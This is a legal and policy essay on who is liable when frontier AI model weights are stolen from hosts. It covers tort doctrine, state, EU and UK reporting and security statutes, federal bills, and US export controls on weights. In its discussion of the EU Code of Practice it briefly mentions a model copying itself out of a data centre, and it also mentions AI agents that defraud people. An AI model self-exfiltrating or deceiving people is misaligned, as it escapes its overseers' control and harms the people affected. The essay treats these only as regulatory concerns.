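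A developer can also be careless in choosing who receives a copy or in transporting it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a trusted outside tester that employs a malicious insider, whom the developer would have discovered with proper checks. When OpenAI supplied the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, its representatives carried them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. If OpenAI had sent them by ordinary post and a hostile state had intercepted them, the victims of any resulting attack would have had a good argument that OpenAI was negligent.

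### The host and the careless employee

A host can say that it promised security to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sometimes defeats that defence. It applies to someone who undertakes services for another, paid or unpaid, and should recognise that they are necessary to protect third people. If that person performs the services carelessly, an outsider who suffers *physical* harm can sue in any of these situations:

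- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the person had taken over a duty that the customer owed the outsider
- the harm happened because the customer or the outsider relied on the services

Suppose a cloud company agrees to guard the building where a developer's weights are kept, and a technician's accomplice enters through a door with a broken lock. If the developer owed the public a duty to store the weights carefully, the cloud company had taken over part of that duty. If the developer posted no guards of its own because the cloud company supplied them, the developer also relied on the cloud company.

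It is harder to prove that the host should have recognised that its guards were there to protect the public. As with bailment, this is easier to prove against a host that sells a frontier model by name and has read its developer's warnings about weapons than against one that only rents out servers.

Courts have also worried about where such liability would stop. In *H.R. Moch v. Rensselaer Water* (1928), a company had contracted to supply water to a city's hydrants, but the pressure failed during a fire and a warehouse burned down. New York's highest court refused to let the warehouse's owner sue, partly because the company would otherwise have owed a duty to everyone in the city. New York still rarely lets outsiders sue over a contractor's broken promise, with exceptions that overlap with section 324A.

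Ramakrishnan would apply a more lenient standard to companies other than the developer. A cloud provider that supplies the computing power for someone else's harmful model, Ramakrishnan suggests, should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. There is less reason for such leniency when the host fails to secure its own building, because it can do that without inspecting the customer's business, as it would have to do to police what the customer's model does.

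If an outsider has a claim, the liability cap in the host's contract doesn't limit it, because the outsider never agreed to the cap. But the contract does define what the host undertook to do, and a host that promised only to keep the power on hasn't undertaken to guard the weights. Section 324A thus gives hosts a reason to promise less, even though it is meant to protect the public.

An employee who carelessly lets the gang in may also be liable, but is rarely worth suing. Someone who clicks on a fraudulent link or leaves a cabinet open is usually doing their job badly rather than pursuing a private aim, so the employer is vicariously liable. The employer might not be liable for an employee who stole the weights. Hartman was likewise responsible for his agent, who left the key in the truck. In California, an employer must also generally reimburse employees for losses that result directly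 from their work.

### How much security a reasonable company would buy

A developer or host that owes strangers a duty has to take only reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand suggested a test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after an unattended barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when *B* is less than *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss it would cause. Many precautions only reduce the probability of an accident, and for those *P* is the size of the reduction.

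As an illustration, suppose a security measure costs $40 million and cuts the chance of theft by two percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion and do $4 billion of harm to strangers.

| Losses counted | Total loss from a theft | Expected saving | Worth $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's alone | $1 billion | $20 million | No |
| The developer's and a quarter of the strangers' | $2 billion | $40 million | Just breaks even |
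| The developer's and all of the strangers' | $5 billion | $100 million | Yes |

A court applying Hand's formula would count the strangers' losses, so leaving out the measure would be negligent. But a developer and a host negotiating a contract have no reason of their own to count those losses. The developer would pay at most $20 million extra for the measure, and the host would need at least $40 million to provide it, so they would leave it out. Both can be fully informed and bargain sensibly and still agree on too little security, because the people who would suffer most of the harm aren't party to the contract.

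On these figures, negligence law can correct this only if the two companies expect to pay for at least a quarter of the harm, or $1 billion of the $4 billion. They might expect to pay less if many victims can't identify the stolen model, prove causation or recover damages for the kind of loss they suffered.

Few juries do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted. In practice, they would look at what other developers do and at any relevant safety law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain in Lawfare that courts often treat breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, and generally treat failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence. The RAND tort report, in findings reprinted in *AI Liability*, lists strong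 information security for weights among the practices developers may wish to adopt for this reason.

Industry practice is a weak standard if the whole industry is behind. Hand also addressed this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they lacked working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer at SL3 could therefore still lose a case even if it shows that its competitors are also at SL3.

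Showing that no security measure could have kept out the state that stole the weights also might not be enough to avoid liability. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer can't escape liability for a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that it had no way to prevent that behaviour, because a court can ask whether it should have released the model at all. The same reasoning could apply to storage. If nothing can protect a very dangerous model in a dozen rented data centres, a reasonable company might keep it in one or two, or not train it yet. But judges may be reluctant to let a jury second-guess such a large decision.

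Evidence about these choices would come mostly from the defendant's own files. A memo rejecting the $40 million measure because it would save the company only $20 million would be very useful to the victims' lawyers. Ramakrishnan warns that tort law can therefore discourage companies from investigating their risks and writing down what they find. An outside security audit could help a developer show that it took care, but if the audit lists 30 weaknesses and the developer fixes only 20, the audit becomes evidence against the developer.

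### Proving that the lapse mattered

The victims also have to show that the particular lapse contributed to the theft. The D.C. Circuit noted that Hartman wouldn't have been liable if the stranger had merely released the truck's brake and let it roll downhill, because the key would then have played no part. Likewise, a developer's carelessness in leaving a backup unencrypted won't help the victims if the thief bribed an engineer to copy the weights from somewhere else.

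Causation can be hard to prove when the missing security measure would only have reduced the risk of theft. A plaintiff normally has to show that the measure would more likely than not have prevented the theft. Suppose the $40 million measure would have cut the risk from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. Out of 100 developers without it, about five would suffer a theft, and three of those would have suffered one even with it. The missing measure therefore accounts for two thefts in five, or 40 per cent, and the plaintiff would normally lose. If the measure would instead have cut the risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected saving would be the same, but its absence would account for two thefts in three and the plaintiff could win.

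Ramakrishnan thinks courts would relax the rule where necessary, as they have in other fields. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Judges also tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is blatant. Both tendencies may well help victims when nobody can estimate the risks, but they would help less if the defendant's expert testified convincingly that the measure would have failed three times out of five.

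The victims must also show that the attackers used the stolen model and needed it. If a gang runs a stolen copy on its own machines, the developer has no logs of what the gang asked it. Ramakrishnan describes this difficulty for models whose weights are public, and it applies equally to stolen ones. Even if investigators find the file on the gang's server, the developer can argue that the gang could have used a freely downloadable model instead. That defence is stronger for an ordinary ransomware attack than for one that required abilities only the best closed models had.

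### Losses of money alone

The patient's family has a stronger claim to damages than the catering firm, because the family's loss follows from a death and negligence law has always compensated for physical injury. The catering firm has lost only money. The economic loss rule, which also hinders a developer's negligence claim against its host, generally bars strangers from recovering such losses unless they result from injury to the plaintiff's own body or property.

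The leading American case on purely financial loss is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The Supreme Court held that the hirer couldn't recover, because the propeller belonged to someone else. The usual justification is that financial losses spread without a natural limit. If a catering firm could sue over lost business, so could its bakery and the bakery's flour supplier.

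In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses near a gas storage site outside Los Angeles, where a leak had driven thousands of residents from their homes. The businesses had lost customers but suffered no property damage, so they couldn't recover their losses in negligence. Many of the most likely victims of stolen weights would also lose money without any physical damage, such as a bank whose systems go down for a week or a saver who is defrauded. The rule's effect on victims whose data is deleted or scrambled is less certain, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

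Section 324A doesn't help these victims either, because it covers only physical harm. In the Hand example, if $3.5 billion of the strangers' $4 billion in losses were purely economic, the developer and the host would be liable for at most $500 million. Including the developer's own $1 billion loss, the measure would be worth $30 million to them, and they still wouldn't buy it.

Ramakrishnan calls gaps of this kind a "remedial black-hole problem" and proposes that courts make developers take care not to create or release AI agents that behave like fraudsters. This duty would cover a model that defrauds someone while pursuing an innocent instruction, but not a thief who uses stolen weights to write fraudulent emails, because the fraudster in that case is human. Ramakrishnan opposes a general duty not to enable other people's fraud, because it would expose to liability anyone who teaches a skill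 that a student later misuses. But guarding a file isn't much like teaching, and a court could impose a duty on careless custodians without imposing one on teachers.

### Stolen explosives and liability without fault

A few activities are so dangerous that whoever does them must pay for any resulting harm, even if they took every reasonable precaution. This is *strict liability*, and storing explosives is a classic example. If it applied to storing model weights, victims would not have to argue over Hand's formula, but they would still have to prove that the stolen weights caused their harm.

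In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into a store holding about 80,000 pounds of explosives outside Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft from it. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. The companies responsible for the store argued that it was in a suitable place, on land the government had set aside for the purpose, and that the thieves had caused the explosion. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies strictly liable. It reasoned that those who create such a risk for their own profit should bear the loss, rather than neighbours who gained nothing from it, and that it was not extraordinary enough for thieves to destroy evidence of a theft to relieve the companies of liability.

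Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for treating frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by frontier models. Its findings refer to the "development and release" of models, but a developer whose weights are stolen did not choose to release them.

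*Yukon* is an inexact precedent for weights. The explosives blew up where the companies had stored them, so the court didn't have to decide who would pay if the thieves had taken the sticks they stole earlier to another town and set them off there. Weights become dangerous only when someone runs the model, usually away from where they were stored. As Ramakrishnan points out, courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things such as guns strictly liable, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* favours strict liability but concedes that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical harm rather than financial loss or data theft.

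Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would make developers too cautious. A model that diagnoses illnesses benefits many people who pay its developer little or nothing. If the developer had to pay for every mistake, it might withdraw a service that did far more good than harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers to make developers pay for the harm and subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target such subsidies precisely enough. Whoever is right about releasing models, the objection is much weaker for storing them. The public gains nothing from a badly guarded server, except perhaps cheaper access to the model, so strict liability would suppress little of benefit.

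A more serious objection concerns harm so large that it would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Because the company can't pay more than it has, its expected payout under strict liability is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion rather than $200 billion.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to the public | Cost plus expected payout |
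|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the company does best with the basic regime, though the public would be far better off with either of the others. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a better incentive, because a careful company can escape liability. That is true of the advanced regime if a court would accept it as reasonable, since the company then pays $50 million and expects to owe nothing further, which is less than $60 million.

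Negligence doesn't encourage the comprehensive regime, although Ramakrishnan says it encourages that one too. Moving from advanced to comprehensive costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula requires it. But a company that met that standard would spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million. If it considered only its own money, it would choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. Concern for its reputation or an insurer that insisted on better security might change its mind. The RAND tort report, whose findings *AI Liability* reprints, accepts that a company's limited assets can leave it with too little reason to take care, and suggests that legislators could set minimum safety requirements for the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

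## Whom AI safety and cybersecurity statutes bind

Legislators have begun to set minimum requirements of the kind RAND's tort report suggested. Most of the new AI statutes bind the company that trained a model, wherever its weights are stored. Older cybersecurity laws, mainly European, bind the companies that run the computers, whoever owns the data on them. Weights in a rented data centre may fall under both kinds of law or neither.

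### California's duty on whoever trained the model

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It binds a "frontier developer", meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the weights or whose machines hold them.

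Under the Act, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it protects "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers a host's technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider. The meaning of "unreleased" is less clear, because a model sold through a website has been released in one sense even though its weights haven't. Since the Act applies the word to the weights, it probably covers any weights that the public can't download.

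The Act sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by describing modest precautions and taking them. But it must follow the framework it publishes, so any voluntary promise it includes there becomes a legal duty. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has been hurt therefore doesn't have to tell the state. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.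 A theft normally has to injure someone before this 24-hour deadline applies.

The injury condition means the law doesn't require anyone to tell officials about a stolen model until after an attack, although an earlier report could let them warn hospitals. The developer may not know when the condition has been met, because it has no logs from the thief's machines. There is a case for some condition, because without one developers would have to report every employee who opened a weights file with an out-of-date permission, and officials might overlook a serious theft among hundreds of trivial reports. But a law could exclude trivial cases without waiting for an injury.

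SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which also covers a theft that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps identify which of a developer's employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. It doesn't widen the duty to report, and the chapter doesn't protect the staff of a host that trains no frontier models.

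Some hosts, such as SpaceX, do train such models, but a developer must report only incidents involving "its frontier models". If a thief copied Claude from a SpaceX data centre, Anthropic would have to report the theft, though SpaceX might be the only company that knew about it. SpaceX could report it voluntarily, because the Office must accept reports from members of the public.

### New York and Illinois from January 2027

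New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to report the theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, notes that the state definitions now require actual harm. New York therefore dropped the broader trigger before the Act's effective date of 1 January 2027.

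The amended Act is stricter than California's in other ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also keep the state informed about who owns them.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but large developers don't have to publish frameworks, including their protections for weights, until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives both dates). During 2027, Illinois will therefore require reports of thefts that injure people, with the same 72-hour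 deadline as New York, but won't require a published plan to prevent such thefts.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the one Pritzker signed, starts the 72-hour period for reporting an incident when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. From 2028, the bill requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it the materials it reasonably needs. The bill doesn't give the auditor any right to a host's door records or system logs, so the auditor can see them only if the developer's contract with the host allows it.

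One clause in that version could reach beyond developers, because it lets the state fine "any person" who "develops, deploys, or operates" a large frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. A cloud company that runs another company's model arguably operates it. But it is the large developer who must file the statement, so a court would probably apply the fine only to developers.

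Neither the developer whose weights were stolen nor the thief's later victims can sue under these provisions. In California only the attorney general can seek the fines, and the Illinois bill expressly creates no private right to sue. Victims could still cite a violation of these provisions as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

### The EU's duty on providers

Under the EU's AI Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". A general-purpose model is presumed to fall into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

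The last phrase makes a developer responsible for doors, cabinets and cables that may belong to someone else. The Act gives the developer no power over the host, so the developer must get inspection rights and security promises by contract. A developer that accepts weak terms because it is short of computing capacity may therefore itself be breaking the law. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights and servers and controlling physical access.

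Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A host doesn't become a provider by storing a model or running it for customers, but it might by modifying the model substantially. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

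The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail what "adequate" means. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must name the kinds of attacker their security is supposed to stop, including insiders. They also agree to a list of protections for weights or to measures that work equally well. The list includes:

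- a register of every device and location where the weights are stored
- encryption in storage and in transit
- confidential computing where possible
- background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights
- limits on who may enter data centres, with regular inspections

These commitments come closer than any American statute to addressing the problem of a technician with physical access to the server cabinet. But they still bind the developer, who could keep a complete register on a service like Amazon's Bedrock only with Amazon's help.

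Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it leads to a result such as death, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Theft of the weights alone might qualify as harm to property, but only if a copied file counts as damaged property, which courts have been reluctant to accept.

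The Code goes further and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. The deadline applies to breaches that the *involvement of the model* led to, which describes a model copying itself out of a data centre better than a technician stealing the weights on a portable drive. Since the Code lists exfiltration and self-exfiltration together, the deadline probably covers both, and a signatory would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

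The EU's rules are weak on models that a company hasn't yet put on the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that stage, whereas California's law specifically covers unreleased weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's duties last for the model's whole life, starting with its main training run. A company that kept a model entirely for its own research could still argue that it was never a provider.

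### Laws that bind the host

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers cloud companies and data centre operators, along with energy suppliers, hospitals and other important services. They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the systems they use to provide their services. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

NIS2 doesn't mention AI models or weights, so a host owes the same basic duty whatever it stores. But its security measures must match the likelihood and severity of an incident, including the effects on society. A host that knows it has dangerous weights should do more to protect them, as a bailee would, and it can't escape the duty by arguing that files aren't goods. The host owes this duty to public authorities, so the developer can't count on being able to sue under it.

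A 2024 Commission regulation adds detail for cloud companies and data centres. They must control entry to their buildings and, as far as feasible, check the backgrounds of employees whose roles call for it. In Europe, therefore, these operators may have a legal duty to vet technicians whom the developer has never met. A developer that offers its models as an online service may also count as a cloud company, and would then owe these duties for its own systems.

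Hosts must report significant incidents to a national authority or emergency response team. They have 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a further month to send a final report. Even if nobody is hurt, an incident at a cloud company is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data the company holds for the service, and an incident at a data centre is significant if physical access to the building is compromised.

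A host could report a theft of weights to the government within a day and still owe the developer no notice under NIS2's customer-notification rule. That rule requires hosts to tell their customers "where appropriate" about incidents likely to harm the service, and quietly copying weights doesn't disrupt the service. On Bedrock, it is also unclear whether the developer is a customer.

California's breach notification statute requires a business that holds personal information it does not own to notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. If hackers stole a developer's payroll records from a host, the host would have to notify the developer. The statute has no equivalent requirement for model weights, which may be worth far more.

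Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are narrower than NIS2. They cover cloud services, which must notify the UK's data protection regulator within 72 hours of any incident that has a substantial impact on their service. A theft of model weights that leaves the service running probably doesn't meet that test.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would close much of this gap. It would extend the rules to data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, which any site running frontier models would exceed. It would also bring in the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines, cover incidents that *could* have a significant impact, and require hosts to tell customers likely to be harmed. Its main duties would start only when ministers bring them into force. Like NIS2, it would protect weights only as part of the data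 on a host's systems.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Three proposals in the US House of Representatives would remove the requirement that someone be hurt. The earliest, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would treat any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Developers would have 15 days to report it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, or 24 hours if lives were at imminent risk.

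The draft also orders the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, to report within a year on the physical and digital protections for the weights of highly capable models and whether those protections are adequate. The section's title mentions data centre security, but its list of contents does not mention data centres separately. Investigators could hardly assess physical protection without visiting some data centres, but the section gives them no express right to enter a host's premises.

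The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. It also warns that the line between development and later activities is hard to draw. Guarding a finished model's weights is hard to classify, for example, because the company has stopped developing the model but may not have released it.

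Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte then moved the frontier provisions from the draft into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the broad definition of an incident and shortens the deadline. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to its weights to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million.

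More important for security, the bill requires the department to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, including for how a developer protects "nonpublic model weights". No American state does this. The department could require developers to use only hosts that pass an inspection, which would bind hosts indirectly because a host that refused inspection would lose those developers' business. However, the bill lets the department choose the level of protection, and the department might require only what developers already do.

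Its definition of an incident is also very wide. An engineer who opens a research variant a day after their permission expires has accessed weights without authorisation, and the bill has no exception for harmless cases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has the same problem with actual access but is narrower on failed attempts, covering an attempted theft only if the developer reasonably thinks it had a credible prospect of success.

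Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report and fine them up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Unlike the state laws, it would also bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that made it, although victims could still sue using evidence they obtained independently. This partly addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from writing down what went wrong.

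Moran's bill also comes closest to covering companies that host model weights. It binds companies that train a designated model and those that modify a model enough, including by fine-tuning, to make it meet the Commerce Department's thresholds. A cloud company that fine-tuned a model for a customer might therefore be covered. None of Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act or the June draft would cover a company that only stored or ran the model.

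None of this is close to becoming law. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later one member, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Another Obernolte bill, which cleared committee in June, would write the federal AI standards office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but it wouldn't require anyone to report a theft. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in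 early January 2027 will lapse.

### When a host discovers a theft

Suppose a cloud company has its European headquarters and some of its servers in Belgium. One Monday in December 2026, its staff discover that someone copied a developer's model weights over the weekend. They suspect a criminal, and nobody has been hurt. The developer is a large Californian company that offers the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice.

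| Law in force | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Does this theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, through Belgian law | Host | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer | AI Office | Without undue delay | Doubtful |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | AI Office | 5 days | Probably |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Not unless it causes death or injury |

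The Belgian authorities would thus have an early warning by Tuesday. The developer's time limits wouldn't start until it learned of the theft, and only its contract would clearly require the host to tell it. Suppose the host takes nine days to tell the developer, the same delay as in the Fireworks breach. If the host made its discovery on day 0, the developer's reports would be due on these days:

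| Rule | Developer's time limit | Latest day for the report | Must someone be hurt first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | Day 14 | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Day 24 | Yes |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Day 12 | Yes |
| June draft (proposed) | 15 days | Day 24 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours | Day 12 | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | 7 days | Day 16 | No |

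A host that is slow to tell the developer can add more delay than the difference between most of these deadlines. Cutting the developer's limit from seven days to three saves four days, while requiring the host to tell the developer within a day would save eight. None of the three federal proposals includes such a requirement.

If someone is hurt, the reporting deadlines under the state laws fall much later. Suppose an attacker uses the stolen copy in an attack that kills a patient on day 60, and investigators trace the attack to the model on day 90. California's 15-day deadline would then fall on day 105, more than three months after the theft. If the developer could see that more deaths were imminent, it would instead have 24 hours to alert the police or another authority.

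If the servers were instead in Oregon and both companies served only American customers, NIS2, the AI Act and the Code would not apply, and SB 53 would require nothing as long as nobody had been hurt. The host might not have to tell the developer about the theft unless their contract required it, and neither company would have to tell the government under any of these laws. The developer could also keep the theft secret from the public, but it couldn't safely keep claiming that nobody had ever stolen its weights, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

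## Export controls on holding weights and on using a model

In the Oregon example, neither company had to tell the government about the theft. But suppose one of the host's engineers in Oregon, a French citizen on a work visa, copies the readable weights while repairing a server. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, that can count as an export to France, even though the weights never left the building.

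The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs these regulations. They cover most commercial goods, software and technology, including many that also have military uses. Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item, the country, the recipient and what the recipient plans to do with it.

### Exports that never cross a border

The regulations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security published them in April 2026, define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. A developer that uploads its weights from California to a data centre in Ireland therefore exports them. A *deemed export* is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, aren't foreign persons.

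A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian, so a developer that may send an item to Canada may also show it to that engineer.

*Release* means revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, either by letting them inspect an item or by passing the information on in speech or writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* that theoretical or potential access isn't a release. For example, nothing is released to a foreign technician who stands next to a server but can't read what is on it.

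Weights fit these definitions awkwardly. The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, the machine-produced form of a program. Weights are also machine-produced, and people can't make much sense of them by reading them. If they counted as object code, a developer could show them to foreign staff in California without a licence but might need one to send the same file abroad.

However, in 2025 the bureau classified weights as technology, and releasing technology to a foreign person can be a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also considers access to the weights themselves probably a release. A usable copy reveals everything in the file, though a glance at the numbers on a screen presumably reveals nothing.

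### Three letters about cloud computing

Companies can ask the bureau how the regulations apply to their business, and it publishes some of its answers as advisory opinions. Three of these opinions concern cloud computing, and all three were still on the bureau's *Advisory Opinions* list in August 2026.

In its earliest advisory opinion on the subject, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told an unnamed company that renting out computing power is a service. The export regulations control goods, software and technology, and a provider that sends none of these to its customer isn't exporting anything. If a customer exports data stored on the provider's machines, the provider isn't the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit from the export. The provider also doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality.

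The letter concerned customers outside the United States. The regulations require an exporter to be in the country, so these customers can't be exporters, and in that situation nobody was. An American developer that moves its own weights is in the country and gets the main benefit of the move, so it will normally be responsible for any licence.

Under the letter, an American company still needs a licence for any service that it knows will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such help is highly probable. A frontier developer that noticed a customer using its model to design a biological weapon therefore couldn't justify continuing by saying that it was only providing a service.

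The letter's conclusion also depended on facts the company had supplied, including that it couldn't see what its customers were running. The letter therefore gives less protection to a host that sells a developer's model by name.

The 2011 opinion responded to a provider that had asked about its foreign network administrators in the United States who could see customers' controlled technology while working. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) quotes the bureau as saying that a provider that isn't an exporter can't make a deemed export when such an administrator monitors or screens the data. The provider therefore needed no licence for its foreign staff.

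Clif Burns, who writes the blog, rightly objected that someone who gives a foreign person controlled technology makes a deemed export even if they are not an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the regulations call it "deemed". The opinion also left out the customer, who had put the technology where foreign staff could see it.

Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) concluded that the customer was responsible for compliance, since no other party remained if neither the host nor its administrator was exporting. The law firm advised customers to have their hosts keep unauthorised foreign staff away from controlled data, but warned that no contract would shift responsibility for compliance to the host. On this view, a developer might recover damages from a host that broke its promise and still have to pay the government's penalty.

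The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned customers who use software on a provider's server without downloading it. A foreign customer sends data to an American server, which processes it and returns the result. The bureau decided that this was not an export of software. DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the bureau's guidance for companies that sell software as an online service. Sending a prompt from Paris to a model in Virginia works in much the same way.

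The bureau did add that there "may be export of technology in this context". It gave no example, but an obvious one is a server that sends back controlled engineering drawings. Other laws may also apply to the service. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* points out that a provider that lets someone in Iran use its software may break the Treasury's sanctions even if it exports nothing under these regulations.

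### Encrypted copies and their keys

By 2016, companies were storing files in data centres around the world, often without knowing which country a file was in. The bureau's rule that year stopped treating the movement of a well-encrypted file as an export. A developer can send, take or store unclassified technology abroad without a licence if it meets these conditions:

- the file stays encrypted all the way from the sender's secure systems to the recipient's
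- nobody else gets the means to decrypt it
- the encryption meets a US government standard or works at least as well
- the developer doesn't deliberately store the file in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China

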